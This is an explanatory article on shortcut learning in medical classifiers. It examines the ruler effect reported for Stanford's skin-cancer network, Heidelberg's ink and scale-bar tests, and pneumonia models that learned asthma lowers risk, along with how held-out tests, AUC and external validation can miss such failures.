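# Why machine-learning models can pass rigorous tests yet learn the wrong thing: shortcut learning cases in medicine

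## What does it mean for a model to pass its tests and still learn the wrong thing?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers for a reason that has little to do with the task. The model scores well on cases like the ones its developers collected, but goes wrong when the cases change or when someone uses its predictions for a new purpose. Two of the best-known examples come from medicine.

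In 2017 a team at Stanford University published a program that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant about as well as 21 dermatologists. Team member Roberto Novoa later explained in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that the program was more likely to call a lesion cancer if the photograph had a ruler in it. In the team's pictures, rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions.

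In an older case, from the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the patients with asthma in these records did die less often. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), attribute this to the aggressive care those patients received.

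Both teams had tested their models on cases kept out of training, which is the standard safeguard, and the scores were good.

### Training and the held-out test

A classifier is a program that takes in a case, such as a photograph or a list of test results, and returns a category or a probability. Developers train it on past cases rather than writing its rules by hand. They give each case a label, which is the answer they want back, such as "malignant" or "benign", "died" or "survived". In training, the program guesses the answer for a case, a formula measures how far the guess is from the label, and the program's internal numbers (its weights) are adjusted so that the next guess is a little closer. Novoa describes the Stanford program, a neural network made of layers of equations, in much the same way. After a wrong answer, the values in the equations change, and this repeats until the program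 classifies most of the images correctly. The program learns only from the images and their labels, and no one tells it what cancer is.

A program with enough weights can memorise its examples, so a good score on the training cases proves little. Developers therefore set some cases aside and score the finished model on those, which is called a held-out test. Caruana and colleagues describe a pneumonia dataset of 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each; 9,847 patients were used for training and 4,352 for the test. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports that the Stanford team used 127,463 images to train and tune its network and 1,942 to test it.

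Training and test data must be kept separate, but sometimes they aren't. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, recall that the developers of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, first split their data by image instead of by patient, which leaked information about patients from the training set into the test set.

Even with a clean random split, the test cases come from the same hospitals, cameras and record-keeping habits as the training cases. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to the common practice of calling the two halves "independent", since both come from one dataset even though no patient appears in both.

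### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Suppose a clinic has photographs of ten patients. A model gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the clinic treats any photograph that scores above 0.5 as suspicious.

| Patient | Biopsy result | Model's score | Flagged at 0.5? | Ruler in the photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| B | malignant | 0.81 | yes | yes |
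| C | malignant | 0.64 | yes | yes |
| D | malignant | 0.35 | no | no |
| E | benign | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| F | benign | 0.42 | no | no |
| G | benign | 0.30 | no | no |
| H | benign | 0.22 | no | no |
| I | benign | 0.15 | no | no |
| J | benign | 0.08 | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as healthy, here five of six, or 83%. Changing the cut-off to improve one tends to worsen the other. If the clinic lowers the cut-off to 0.33, the model also catches patient D, raising sensitivity to 100%, but it falsely flags patient F, reducing specificity to 67%.

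AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a choice of cut-off. It is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The table holds 24 such pairs (four malignant times six benign), and the model ranks 21 of them correctly, so its AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0, but how high a good score must be depends on the problem. The Stanford network reached at least 0.91 on each of its three tasks. On one of the pneumonia datasets of the 1990s, the best neural network reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors.

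Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor guide when a disease is rare. In the pneumonia data, 10.86% of patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everybody would be right 89% of the time and would miss every death. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) warn in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* that when fewer than one case in ten is positive, a model can show 90% accuracy and still miss half the positive cases.

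Going by the last column of the table, a program that ignored the skin and flagged every photograph with a ruler in it would flag A, B, C and E, the same four patients the model flagged. Its sensitivity would also be 75% and its specificity 83%, so nobody could tell from those two figures which program had looked at the lesion.

### What the other medical tests add

The held-out test is the most basic level of evaluation. At the next level, developers give the same cases to doctors and to the model and compare the results. The Stanford team did this with 376 of its test images. The comparison puts the model's score in context, since a sensitivity of 75% means little without knowing how specialists do on the same images. But those images come from the same collection, so if rulers appear more often alongside cancer in the collection, they also do so in the images the dermatologists see.

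In external validation, researchers test the finished model on new data from hospitals, devices or periods other than those behind the training examples. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) distinguishes internal validation, which checks reproducibility and overfitting in the original patient population, from external validation, which checks whether the model works in other settings. External validation could reveal that a model relies on rulers, because another clinic may put a ruler in every photograph or in none.

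The drop can be large. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a system for spotting abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity, at one fixed cut-off, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. It also cites a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging AI included any external validation, though that figure is now old. Passing a test at one outside hospital is also weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere. Lasko and colleagues describe a familiar sequence in which a model does badly at a second site, recovers once its developers add that site's data to the training set, and then does little better than chance at a third.

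All these tests can use records of past care. A prospective study runs the model on new patients as they arrive. The strictest form is a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model and compares their outcomes. A model can be accurate without improving those outcomes. Kelly and colleagues mention a randomised trial of software that interpreted cardiotocographs (traces of the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions) during labour. The trial found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies.

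Few AI medical devices are tested for their effect on patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 2025. They could link 34 to a registered trial, and three to a trial that measured something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or readmission. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, since the search for registrations relied on links in the agency's summaries, but it would have to have missed a great many trials for such testing to be common.

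### How a shortcut differs from overfitting

The word "shortcut" in this sense owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. In a toy example, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them only by position.

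At least three rules would have solved the original task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Held-out pictures with the old arrangement cannot show which rule the model learned, because all three give the right answers. People assume shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the training data indicated this.

Shortcut learning is easy to confuse with overfitting, the more familiar way for a model to go wrong. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its particular training examples, such as a stray hair across one corner of three malignant lesion images. Those accidents don't recur in the held-out cases, so the score drops and the developers discover the problem. The ruler pattern runs through the whole collection, including the held-out cases, so a model that relies on it still scores well. More data of the same kind helps with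 overfitting but may do nothing about a shortcut.

Many shortcuts arise from a confounder, a factor linked to both an input and the outcome, so that the two occur together without one causing the other. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. The hospital was the confounder because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so the token helped predict the disease without affecting anybody's lungs. Medical writers also use "confounder" more loosely, to mean the misleading signal itself. Banerjee and colleagues apply it to the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Models trained to find collapsed lungs learned to associate them with the tube and missed cases without one.

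Researchers call models that learn shortcuts "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with his hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) reports tests in which the horse wore large blinders. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the person asking, and two out of 35 when he could not. He was watching for a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when he reached the right number. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to skin-cancer classifiers.

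### When the data change, and when the use changes

The ruler fits the definition that Geirhos and colleagues give, but the asthma rule fits it less well. A skin classifier that relies on rulers becomes unreliable when the photographs no longer include them. Novoa's team planned to try theirs on real patients with a smartphone camera, and few people photograph a mole next to a ruler. The asthma rule, however, would probably hold up on new data from any hospital that rushes asthmatic patients into intensive care.

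The asthma rule fails when it is used to decide who needs hospital care. The researchers wanted to use predicted risk to choose which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. A patient whom the model scores as low risk because of asthma might then miss the treatment that made the risk low. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that the same model would serve an insurance company well. The insurer wants to know how many patients will die under care as it is, and under that care asthma does predict a lower risk. Lasko and colleagues explain that the records could be used to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the doctors needed to know how likely the patient was to survive without it.

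To cover both cases, the definition has to be a little wider than the original. A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the data at hand, is not what the model was meant to learn, and fails when conditions or use change. Some shortcuts, like the ruler, fail when the data change, so external validation can catch them. Others, like asthma, hold in all the routine data anyone is likely to collect and mislead only once the model is used to guide a decision, so external validation can miss them.

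This second kind of failure also occurs in cancer care. *From algorithms to action* (2024) describes how models that look accurate in validation studies may do harm when doctors use them to choose treatments. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who would have gained most go without it and die sooner, as the model predicted. The survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model's AUC goes up even though its use has harmed patients.

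## What is known about the skin-cancer classifier and the rulers?

The Stanford program is a convolutional neural network, a model that learns its own visual features from labelled images. Many earlier programs for skin lesions needed people to outline the lesion and decide what to measure in it. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained theirs using only pixels and disease names. This let them use a very large and mixed collection of photographs. It also meant the network could use anything in a photograph that helped predict the right label, including objects next to the skin.

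### How the Stanford team built and tested the network

The team started with a network already trained to sort about 1.28 million ordinary photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They replaced its final layer and retrained the whole network on skin images. These came from a collection of 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases, drawn from 18 online repositories curated by clinicians and from Stanford's hospital.

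Most of these images were everyday clinical photographs. Only 3,374 were dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier that reduces glare from the skin and shows the lesion in more detail. Dermoscopic images are much more uniform than photographs. Novoa told Dermatology Times that they are always taken from the same distance, with similar lighting, and that most earlier studies had relied on them.

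The network learned 757 narrow disease classes, not just "benign" and "malignant". To get a probability of melanoma, the team added up the probabilities of all the melanoma classes. If the network gave 0.3 to one melanoma subtype, 0.2 to another and 0 to the rest, the lesion's probability of melanoma was 0.5.

The labels varied in quality. Dermatologists had labelled many of the training images by eye, without a biopsy (a tissue sample that a pathologist examines). For the comparison with doctors, the team used only lesions with a biopsy result. One test used images of 65 carcinomas and 70 benign growths called seborrhoeic keratoses, another used images of 33 melanomas and 97 benign moles, and the last used dermoscopic images of 71 melanomas and 40 benign moles.

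Between 21 and 25 dermatologists took each test. For every image, they chose either to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient, so each doctor had one sensitivity and one specificity. The network gives a probability, so the team could vary the cut-off from 0 to 1 and plot the network's sensitivity and specificity at each one. Most of the doctors' results fell below that curve, so the network would have outperformed them at a suitable cut-off. The areas under the curves (AUCs) were all above 0.91 and changed by less than 0.03 when the team used all its biopsy-proven images (707, 225 and 1,010 for the three tasks).

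The team also tried to prevent leakage between the training and test sets. Some lesions appeared in several images, so the team used metadata and appearance to group similar images and kept each group in one set. This did not address rulers, because images of two different patients' moles still counted as separate cases even if both included a ruler.

Esteva and colleagues describe the test images as coming from independent sources: Stanford's hospital, a library at the University of Edinburgh and the public ISIC Archive. But they list the same three among the sources of the whole dataset. If training images also came from these sources, the test images would probably reflect the same habits about when to measure a lesion.

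### Where the ruler report comes from

The *Nature* paper doesn't mention rulers, and a reader could easily conclude that the network looked only at lesions. The team made saliency maps, overlays marking the pixels that most affected the output, for nine example images, one for each broad disease group. From these they concluded that the network "ignores background and healthy skin". Nine images are not many to support a statement about a collection of this size, and the team did not report a test with rulers.

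The rulers came up in interviews after the paper was published. Novoa told The Daily Beast that algorithms, like people, can learn biases, and the article gives the ruler as an example from the team's own study. The year after the paper, Novoa told Dermatology Times that a ruler made the classifier more likely to diagnose cancer, giving this as a small example of the biases that data can introduce.

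Rulers and cancer go together in these pictures because dermatologists measure a lesion when they think it might be a tumour, so that a later measurement will show whether it has grown. They rarely measure a mole that looks harmless. A ruler in the picture is therefore a sign that somebody who had examined the patient was already worried, and a network can use that sign without assessing the lesion. But the network has no information about why the ruler is there, so a ruler in the frame for some other reason could also raise the score.

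Scholars writing about the ruler usually cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page letter in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. Three of its five authors (Kuprel, Novoa and Ko) had worked on the *Nature* paper. The letter replies to two others, one of them titled "Automated Dermatological Diagnosis: Hype or Reality?", and its abstract mentions hurdles and "possible pitfalls" in general terms. So the ruler example entered the literature through correspondence and press interviews, not through an experiment that the team wrote up.

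Neither the paper nor the interviews report how many photographs included rulers, what share of those showed cancer, how much the rulers affected the network's scores, or how the team noticed the effect.

Outsiders can't settle the matter either, because they would need the training images, which were kept private under restrictions on their use. The test sets are a different case, since Esteva and colleagues direct readers to the ISIC Archive and the Edinburgh library for them. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, a later paper on skin-lesion classifiers, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that the Stanford team released neither training nor test data, making the results impossible to reproduce.

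Novoa's remark also doesn't prove that rulers biased the network, because, taken literally, it would be true even of a network that rulers did not affect. If lesions photographed with a ruler are more often malignant, any competent classifier will call more of them malignant, just as a good dermatologist would. Novoa clearly meant more than this, because he offered the remark as an example of bias. Demonstrating that bias requires showing the network the same lesion with and without a ruler, and neither interview mentions such a comparison.

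The Daily Beast places the link between rulers and cancer "in the set of biopsy images", and the team used the biopsy-proven images for testing. If that description is accurate, the rulers may have raised the network's test score as well as shaping what it learned. But the phrase is the journalist's, and it may refer loosely to the whole collection.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila's *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) is the closest thing to an outside check. They labelled 2,594 dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive and 872 from a teaching atlas by hand for the presence of rulers, ink, hair, gel bubbles and three other extraneous features. None of the seven correlated more than modestly with malignancy.

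Networks can easily learn to detect rulers. One that Bissoto and colleagues trained to do so reached an AUC of 0.982 on the ISIC images, and 0.881 when a black box hid 90% of each picture. How well rulers predict the diagnosis depends on the collection, and in these two they predicted little. This doesn't refute Novoa, whose collection consisted mostly of ordinary photographs from many other places, but it does mean that nobody should assume a strong link between rulers and cancer in every set of skin images.

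### Retellings that go too far

The story has become exaggerated as people have retold it. Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research papers, has collected social-media posts about the Stanford study. One post cites the study as an example of models that fail badly on real-world data, and says "the model is using rulers to make predictions". Another calls the ruler the classic "fake out" of medical neural networks.

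Novoa described a tendency for the network to call a lesion cancer more often when there was a ruler in the image. A network with that tendency may still get most of its information from the lesion, and there is some evidence that this one did. In a separate exercise, the team had the network sort images into nine groups of skin disease, including lymphomas, inflammatory conditions and inherited disorders. It averaged 55.4% accuracy across the groups, where guessing would give about 11%, and two dermatologists scored 53.3% and 55.0%. A ruler would probably not help much in telling an inflamed rash from an inherited disorder. The result is enough to rule out the idea that the network detected only rulers, though not all of the labels were confirmed by biopsy, and Esteva and colleagues treat the exercise only as a sign that the network was learning something relevant.

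Concluding that the effect was trivial would be just as wrong. Novoa called it a small example, but without figures, "small" is as unsupported as "classic fake out".

Nobody had yet used the program to diagnose patients when Novoa spoke to Dermatology Times, and the trial on real patients was still only a plan. Esteva and colleagues wrote that the program still needed evaluation in a real clinical setting, and the Daily Beast describes the work as a proof of concept on retrospective data. None of these accounts describes a patient harmed because of a ruler.

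The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives a different version, in which an AI learns from images taken at a cancer clinic that often uses rulers and a general dermatology clinic with a different camera. The mechanism is plausible, but the description doesn't match the Stanford collection, which came from 18 repositories and a hospital, so the two accounts are better kept separate.

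Researchers also overstate the evidence. *CAMEO* (2026), which presents a method for training skin classifiers, describes a ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of images in HAM10000, a public dermoscopic collection. The method sensibly blanks out that corner of the heat maps it uses to locate lesions. But the paper also cites earlier work by Bissoto's group, in which networks still did well with the lesion hidden, as evidence that networks exploit rulers, ink, hair and frame borders. When the same group went on to label such features by hand, it found modest correlations. The group thought the networks were more likely exploiting something people can't easily see, such as slight differences in equipment, though many weak signals might also add up.

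### Surgical ink on the same lesions

Julia Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University made the comparison missing from the Stanford accounts, but with a different network and with surgical ink instead of rulers. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They collected dermoscopic images of 130 lesions, of which 107 were benign moles and 23 were melanomas. Each lesion appeared once without markings and once with marks in gentian violet, the ink surgeons use to draw on skin. Some of the marks were real ink on the patient's skin and others were added digitally, according to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021). The Heidelberg team then cropped the marked images by hand to leave only the lesion.

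| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The moles were the same with and without ink, so harder cases can't explain the worse result. The drop in specificity is also too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and from 36.7% to 55.2% with it. The rise in sensitivity from 95.7% to 100% tells us very little, because with only 23 melanomas it reflects a single extra melanoma detected.

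With clinicians' markings, the share of moles that the network wrongly flagged rose by about 38 percentage points, from 15.9% to 54.2%. False alarms more than tripled, from 17 to 58. The Jerusalem Post, apparently referring to this experiment, misreported the increase as "40% more false positives", which would mean about 24 false alarms.

Cropping the ink out of the marked images reduced false alarms from 58 to three, but removing the ink cannot explain the whole drop, because the unmarked images still produced 17. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and anything else at the edges, and it may make the lesion fill more of the picture. Any of these changes could have helped. Comparing marked with unmarked images is therefore the cleaner test of the ink itself.

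Cropping isn't an easy remedy either. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei point out that an experienced dermatologist has to do it, to avoid cutting away something important. Winkler and colleagues recommended leaving ink out of images meant for such a network, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei say it is unrealistic to expect every dermatologist to change their habits.

### How specificity can collapse while the AUC holds up

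Ink markings on the skin cut the classifier's specificity almost in half but lowered its AUC only from 0.969 to 0.922. This is possible because specificity depends on the cut-off used to call a lesion malignant, and AUC does not.

Suppose a network gives two melanomas scores of 0.75 and 0.60, and four moles scores of 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all six correctly. If ink adds 0.2 to every score, the melanomas rise to 0.95 and 0.80 and the moles to 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. Three of the four moles are now above the cut-off, so specificity falls from 100% to 25%. But both melanomas still rank above every mole, so the AUC is still 1.0.

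The ink affected the real network in roughly this way, though less neatly. It mainly pushed scores up across the board, but it also disturbed the ranking somewhat. Pairing each of the 23 melanomas with each of the 107 moles gives 2,461 pairs. The AUC of 0.969 without ink means that the network ranked about 76 of these pairs in the wrong order, and the AUC of 0.922 with ink means about 192.

A higher cut-off would not solve the problem, because only some lesions in a clinic have ink around them, and a cut-off that suits those would miss melanomas among the rest. In the example, an inked mole at 0.65 ranks above an unmarked melanoma at 0.60. The AUC of 0.922 doesn't include comparisons of this kind, since it ranks inked lesions only against other inked lesions. The damage to the ranking could well be worse in a mixed group of patients.

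### Scale bars

The second Heidelberg experiment is closer to the Stanford rulers. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a network from the German company FotoFinder that had by then been trained on more than 150,000 images. They again used 107 moles and 23 melanomas. This time they added scale bars in six designs from different manufacturers, which made seven versions of each lesion and 910 images in all. They added the bars digitally, so the rest of the picture, including the lighting and angle, stayed the same.

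Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. It detected 20 of the 23 melanomas and wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 benign moles. Four of the six scale bars significantly reduced specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%, which means the network wrongly flagged at least 60 of the moles and, in the worst case, all 107. Sensitivity stayed between 87% and 95.7%, with no significant change.

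Two of the bars also lowered the AUC significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520. At 0.520, the network was barely better than guessing at telling melanomas from moles. At least two other bars lowered specificity without a significant loss of AUC, much as the ink had done.

Together, the two experiments show that something other than the lesion can greatly change this kind of network's answer. They don't show how often that happens in clinics. The Heidelberg team added the same type of mark to every lesion in a set, whereas in practice only some lesions have marks. The lesions were also fairly easy to classify. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei attribute the high scores on the Heidelberg images to their clear visual cues, and a network might do worse on harder lesions with or without a mark.

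### Did the training data cause it?

These results don't prove the Stanford story, in which a network learns to treat marks as a sign of cancer because they appear beside cancers in its training images. The Heidelberg team wrote only that a predominance of markings among the melanomas used for training "may have induced" the association. Their heat maps connected the false alarms to the blue ink but don't show how the network came to respond to it.

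Going further would require examining the training images, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that both the network and its training data are proprietary. The Stanford team has made a statement about its network's training data, but no published comparison shows how that network classifies the same lesion with and without a ruler. The Heidelberg tests provide excellent comparisons, but there is no public information about how often ink or scale bars appeared beside melanomas in training.

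The main rival explanation is that the ink was unfamiliar. Training adjusts a network's answers only for the sorts of images in the training set. If that set contained hardly any ink, the network would not have learned to ignore a violet line, and its output could be almost anything. The network might also have processed the ink as part of the lesion, since some melanomas contain bluish areas that a violet stroke could resemble. Neither explanation requires the training images to have shown ink beside melanomas.

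The direction of the errors seems to favour a learned association between the markings and melanoma. The ink and the four harmful scale bars all produced false alarms, whereas unfamiliar input might lower scores as often as it raises them. This is weak evidence, because the network may give higher scores to dark, sharp-edged structures in general, in which case almost anything drawn on the image would raise the score. The two scale bars that did no significant harm add little evidence either way, since those designs may have come from clinics with few melanomas or may just have been fainter or smaller.

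Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested whether a skewed training set could produce the effect. They took public ISIC images, removed the benign lesions that had ink, and added many altered copies of the malignant lesions that had it. They trained a network on these images and tested it on the Heidelberg lesions. Its AUC was 0.990 on the plain images and 0.902 on the inked ones. When they skewed the training data in the same way for rulers, the AUC was 0.999 on plain images and 0.831 on images with rulers added.

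A strong enough link between marks and cancer in the training data can therefore cause this kind of failure, but this doesn't show that such a link caused it in the commercial network. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei chose the amount of skew to match the bias the Heidelberg team had reported, so the similar size of the effect is not evidence that the original training data had a similar skew.

The manufacturer could test the Heidelberg team's suggestion by counting how often ink appears beside melanomas and beside moles in the training images. The suggestion would be strongly supported if ink were much more common beside melanomas, and doubtful if ink were equally common in both groups or nearly absent.

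Retraining the network would give a firmer answer. One version would be trained on images without ink, and another on images where ink appears mainly beside benign moles. If the first version still scored inked moles as more dangerous, a learned association with ink could not be the reason. If the second began to score inked lesions as safer, that would show that the network's response to ink depends on which lesions the ink appeared beside in training. A similar experiment could use public data, since coloured calibration patches appear only beside benign lesions in one ISIC collection.

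In a simpler test, which needs no retraining, researchers could add marks that no clinic uses, such as a green zigzag, to the same 130 lesions. If these marks increased false alarms as much as surgical ink did, that would suggest the network errs because the marks are unfamiliar, although a network that had learned to associate ink with cancer might also react to any coloured line. Retraining the network on images with ink spread evenly over moles and melanomas could fix the fault but would not show which explanation was right, because it would both make ink familiar and remove its association with cancer.

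## Why did pneumonia models score asthma as low risk?

The pneumonia models used a table of facts about each patient, including whether the patient had asthma, instead of photographs. Some of the models were simple enough for a person to read how they used the asthma entry. The Heidelberg researchers had to infer from test results what their network might have learned, but somebody in the pneumonia project saw the link between asthma and low risk written out as a rule.

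### Choosing who could stay at home

In the 1990s, doctors and computer scientists, most of them at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. Treating these patients at home would save money, and people with a mild case are usually more comfortable there. Hospital stays also carry risks, especially for patients with weak immune systems.

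The 14,199 patient records in the group's first dataset came from MedisGroups, a commercial database covering 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. From more than 250 recorded findings, clinicians picked the 46 they knew or suspected to be related to death from pneumonia, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray results.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used these records to compare eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network, a rule learner and a method that looks up the 400 most similar past patients. To reflect the decision doctors would face, the main test had each model pick out the patients it rated most likely to survive, and the team counted how many of those had died. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died, compared with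 about 11% of all patients. When the models picked anywhere from the safest 10% to the safest 60%, their error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other.

Everyone in the database had been in hospital, so the test could not measure who would survive at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have made this assumption unnecessary, but they considered such a trial unethical because it would probably have kept some severely ill people at home.

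The assumption is reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old with a mild infection, but not for anyone who survives because of the hospital care.

A smaller mismatch was that the database held each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so the models' inputs may have included information that a doctor deciding on admission would not yet have seen.

### How large the neural network's lead was

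Rich Caruana, who trained the neural network, recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that it was the most accurate model anyone could train on the data. Caruana and colleagues put its lead over logistic regression on the MedisGroups patients at only about 0.02 in AUC. In the 1997 comparison, the team could hardly tell the models apart by their error rates, and estimated that confirming a difference between logistic regression and any of the others would take at least 27,000 patients, and about 450,000 on average.

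The much larger gap that people usually quote, 0.86 against 0.77, comes from models that predicted a different outcome in different patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, from five medical institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia. The models predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care. The team trained the models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686, of whom 79 had a dire outcome.

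The winning neural network used two new techniques. One trained it to predict related outcomes at the same time, such as length of stay and hospital costs, so that what it learned about those could improve the main prediction. The other trained it to rank patients by risk instead of trying to output exactly 0 or 1 for each.

The gap in AUC exaggerates the advantage of neural networks. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 when the team trained it on only 800 patients, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their way of selecting variables had hurt it on the full set. An ordinary neural network scored 0.854. The rule learner, whose output people could read, scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the top-scoring model. On these patients, choosing a readable model would have lowered AUC by about 0.01 if the team had used the rules, and by 0.09 only if it had used that particular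 logistic regression.

### One rule among hundreds

Richard Ambrosino, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, worked on the rule-based models. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how these models worked on the MedisGroups data. One program searched the training cases for rules of the form "if these findings are present, predict this class". One rule classed patients as low risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. Another classed patients as high risk if their systolic blood pressure was below 60. A second program then chose a subset of the rules that worked well together. When the chosen rules gave different predictions for a patient, a vote decided the class, with stronger rules counting for more. Patients whom no rule covered were classed as high risk.

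The doctors wanted about 99% of the patients in the low-risk class to survive. Ambrosino's team therefore penalized the program more for classifying a patient who died as low risk than for the opposite mistake. With equal penalties, the rules put 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk class, and 422 of those died. With a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, they put 1,521 patients in that class, and 15 died. Overall accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, but the second set of rules was far more useful to a doctor deciding whom to send home.

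Even this cautious scoring could not prevent the asthma problem. When a patient with asthma survived because of intensive care, a "low risk" prediction counted as correct, so a rule that labeled such patients low risk scored well.

Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) recounts how Ambrosino noticed the asthma rule one night while training the model, found it strange, and showed it to Caruana. Caruana recalls that they asked the project's doctors about it at the next meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. They suggested that, besides receiving aggressive treatment, people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and so get to a doctor sooner.

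Ambrosino's published rules classify patients as "low risk" or "high risk" but don't advise treating anyone at home, as the asthma rule does in the book's version. His team chose those names deliberately because the data included only hospital patients, although they planned to use the predictions to send low-risk patients home. The asthma rule also wouldn't have decided a case alone, because the model counted votes from other rules. A patient with asthma and dangerously low blood pressure would probably still have been classified as high risk. The rule was most dangerous for people with asthma whose other findings looked unremarkable.

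The asthma rule was also easy to miss. In the 1997 comparison, the rule learner produced a pool of 738 rules, and the final models contained between 90 and 427 of them. The rules were readable, but someone still had to read through them and notice the one about asthma.

### What the researchers saw and what they inferred

The asthma rule does not appear in either of the 1990s papers, which only list asthma as a variable. The account of the rule comes from what Caruana and colleagues wrote and said two decades later. They attribute it to "one of the pneumonia datasets" without naming which one. The dataset was probably MedisGroups, because the final rules for the smaller dataset used 22 variables, none of which appears to be asthma.

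There is still good reason to believe the story. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the MedisGroups records, found the same pattern and published the curve. They also report that logistic regression gave asthma a negative weight in the 1990s. But none of the papers on these patients gives the number with asthma or their death rate, so readers can't judge how strong the raw pattern was.

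The claim that the neural network had also learned the pattern is an inference. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it "certainly" had, and in 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure". They are very likely right, because the network received all 46 variables, including asthma, and was at least as accurate as two simpler models that had both learned the pattern. The team could have checked this directly, without understanding the network's internal workings, by giving it each test patient's record once with asthma and once without and comparing the predictions. None of the accounts mentions anyone doing this.

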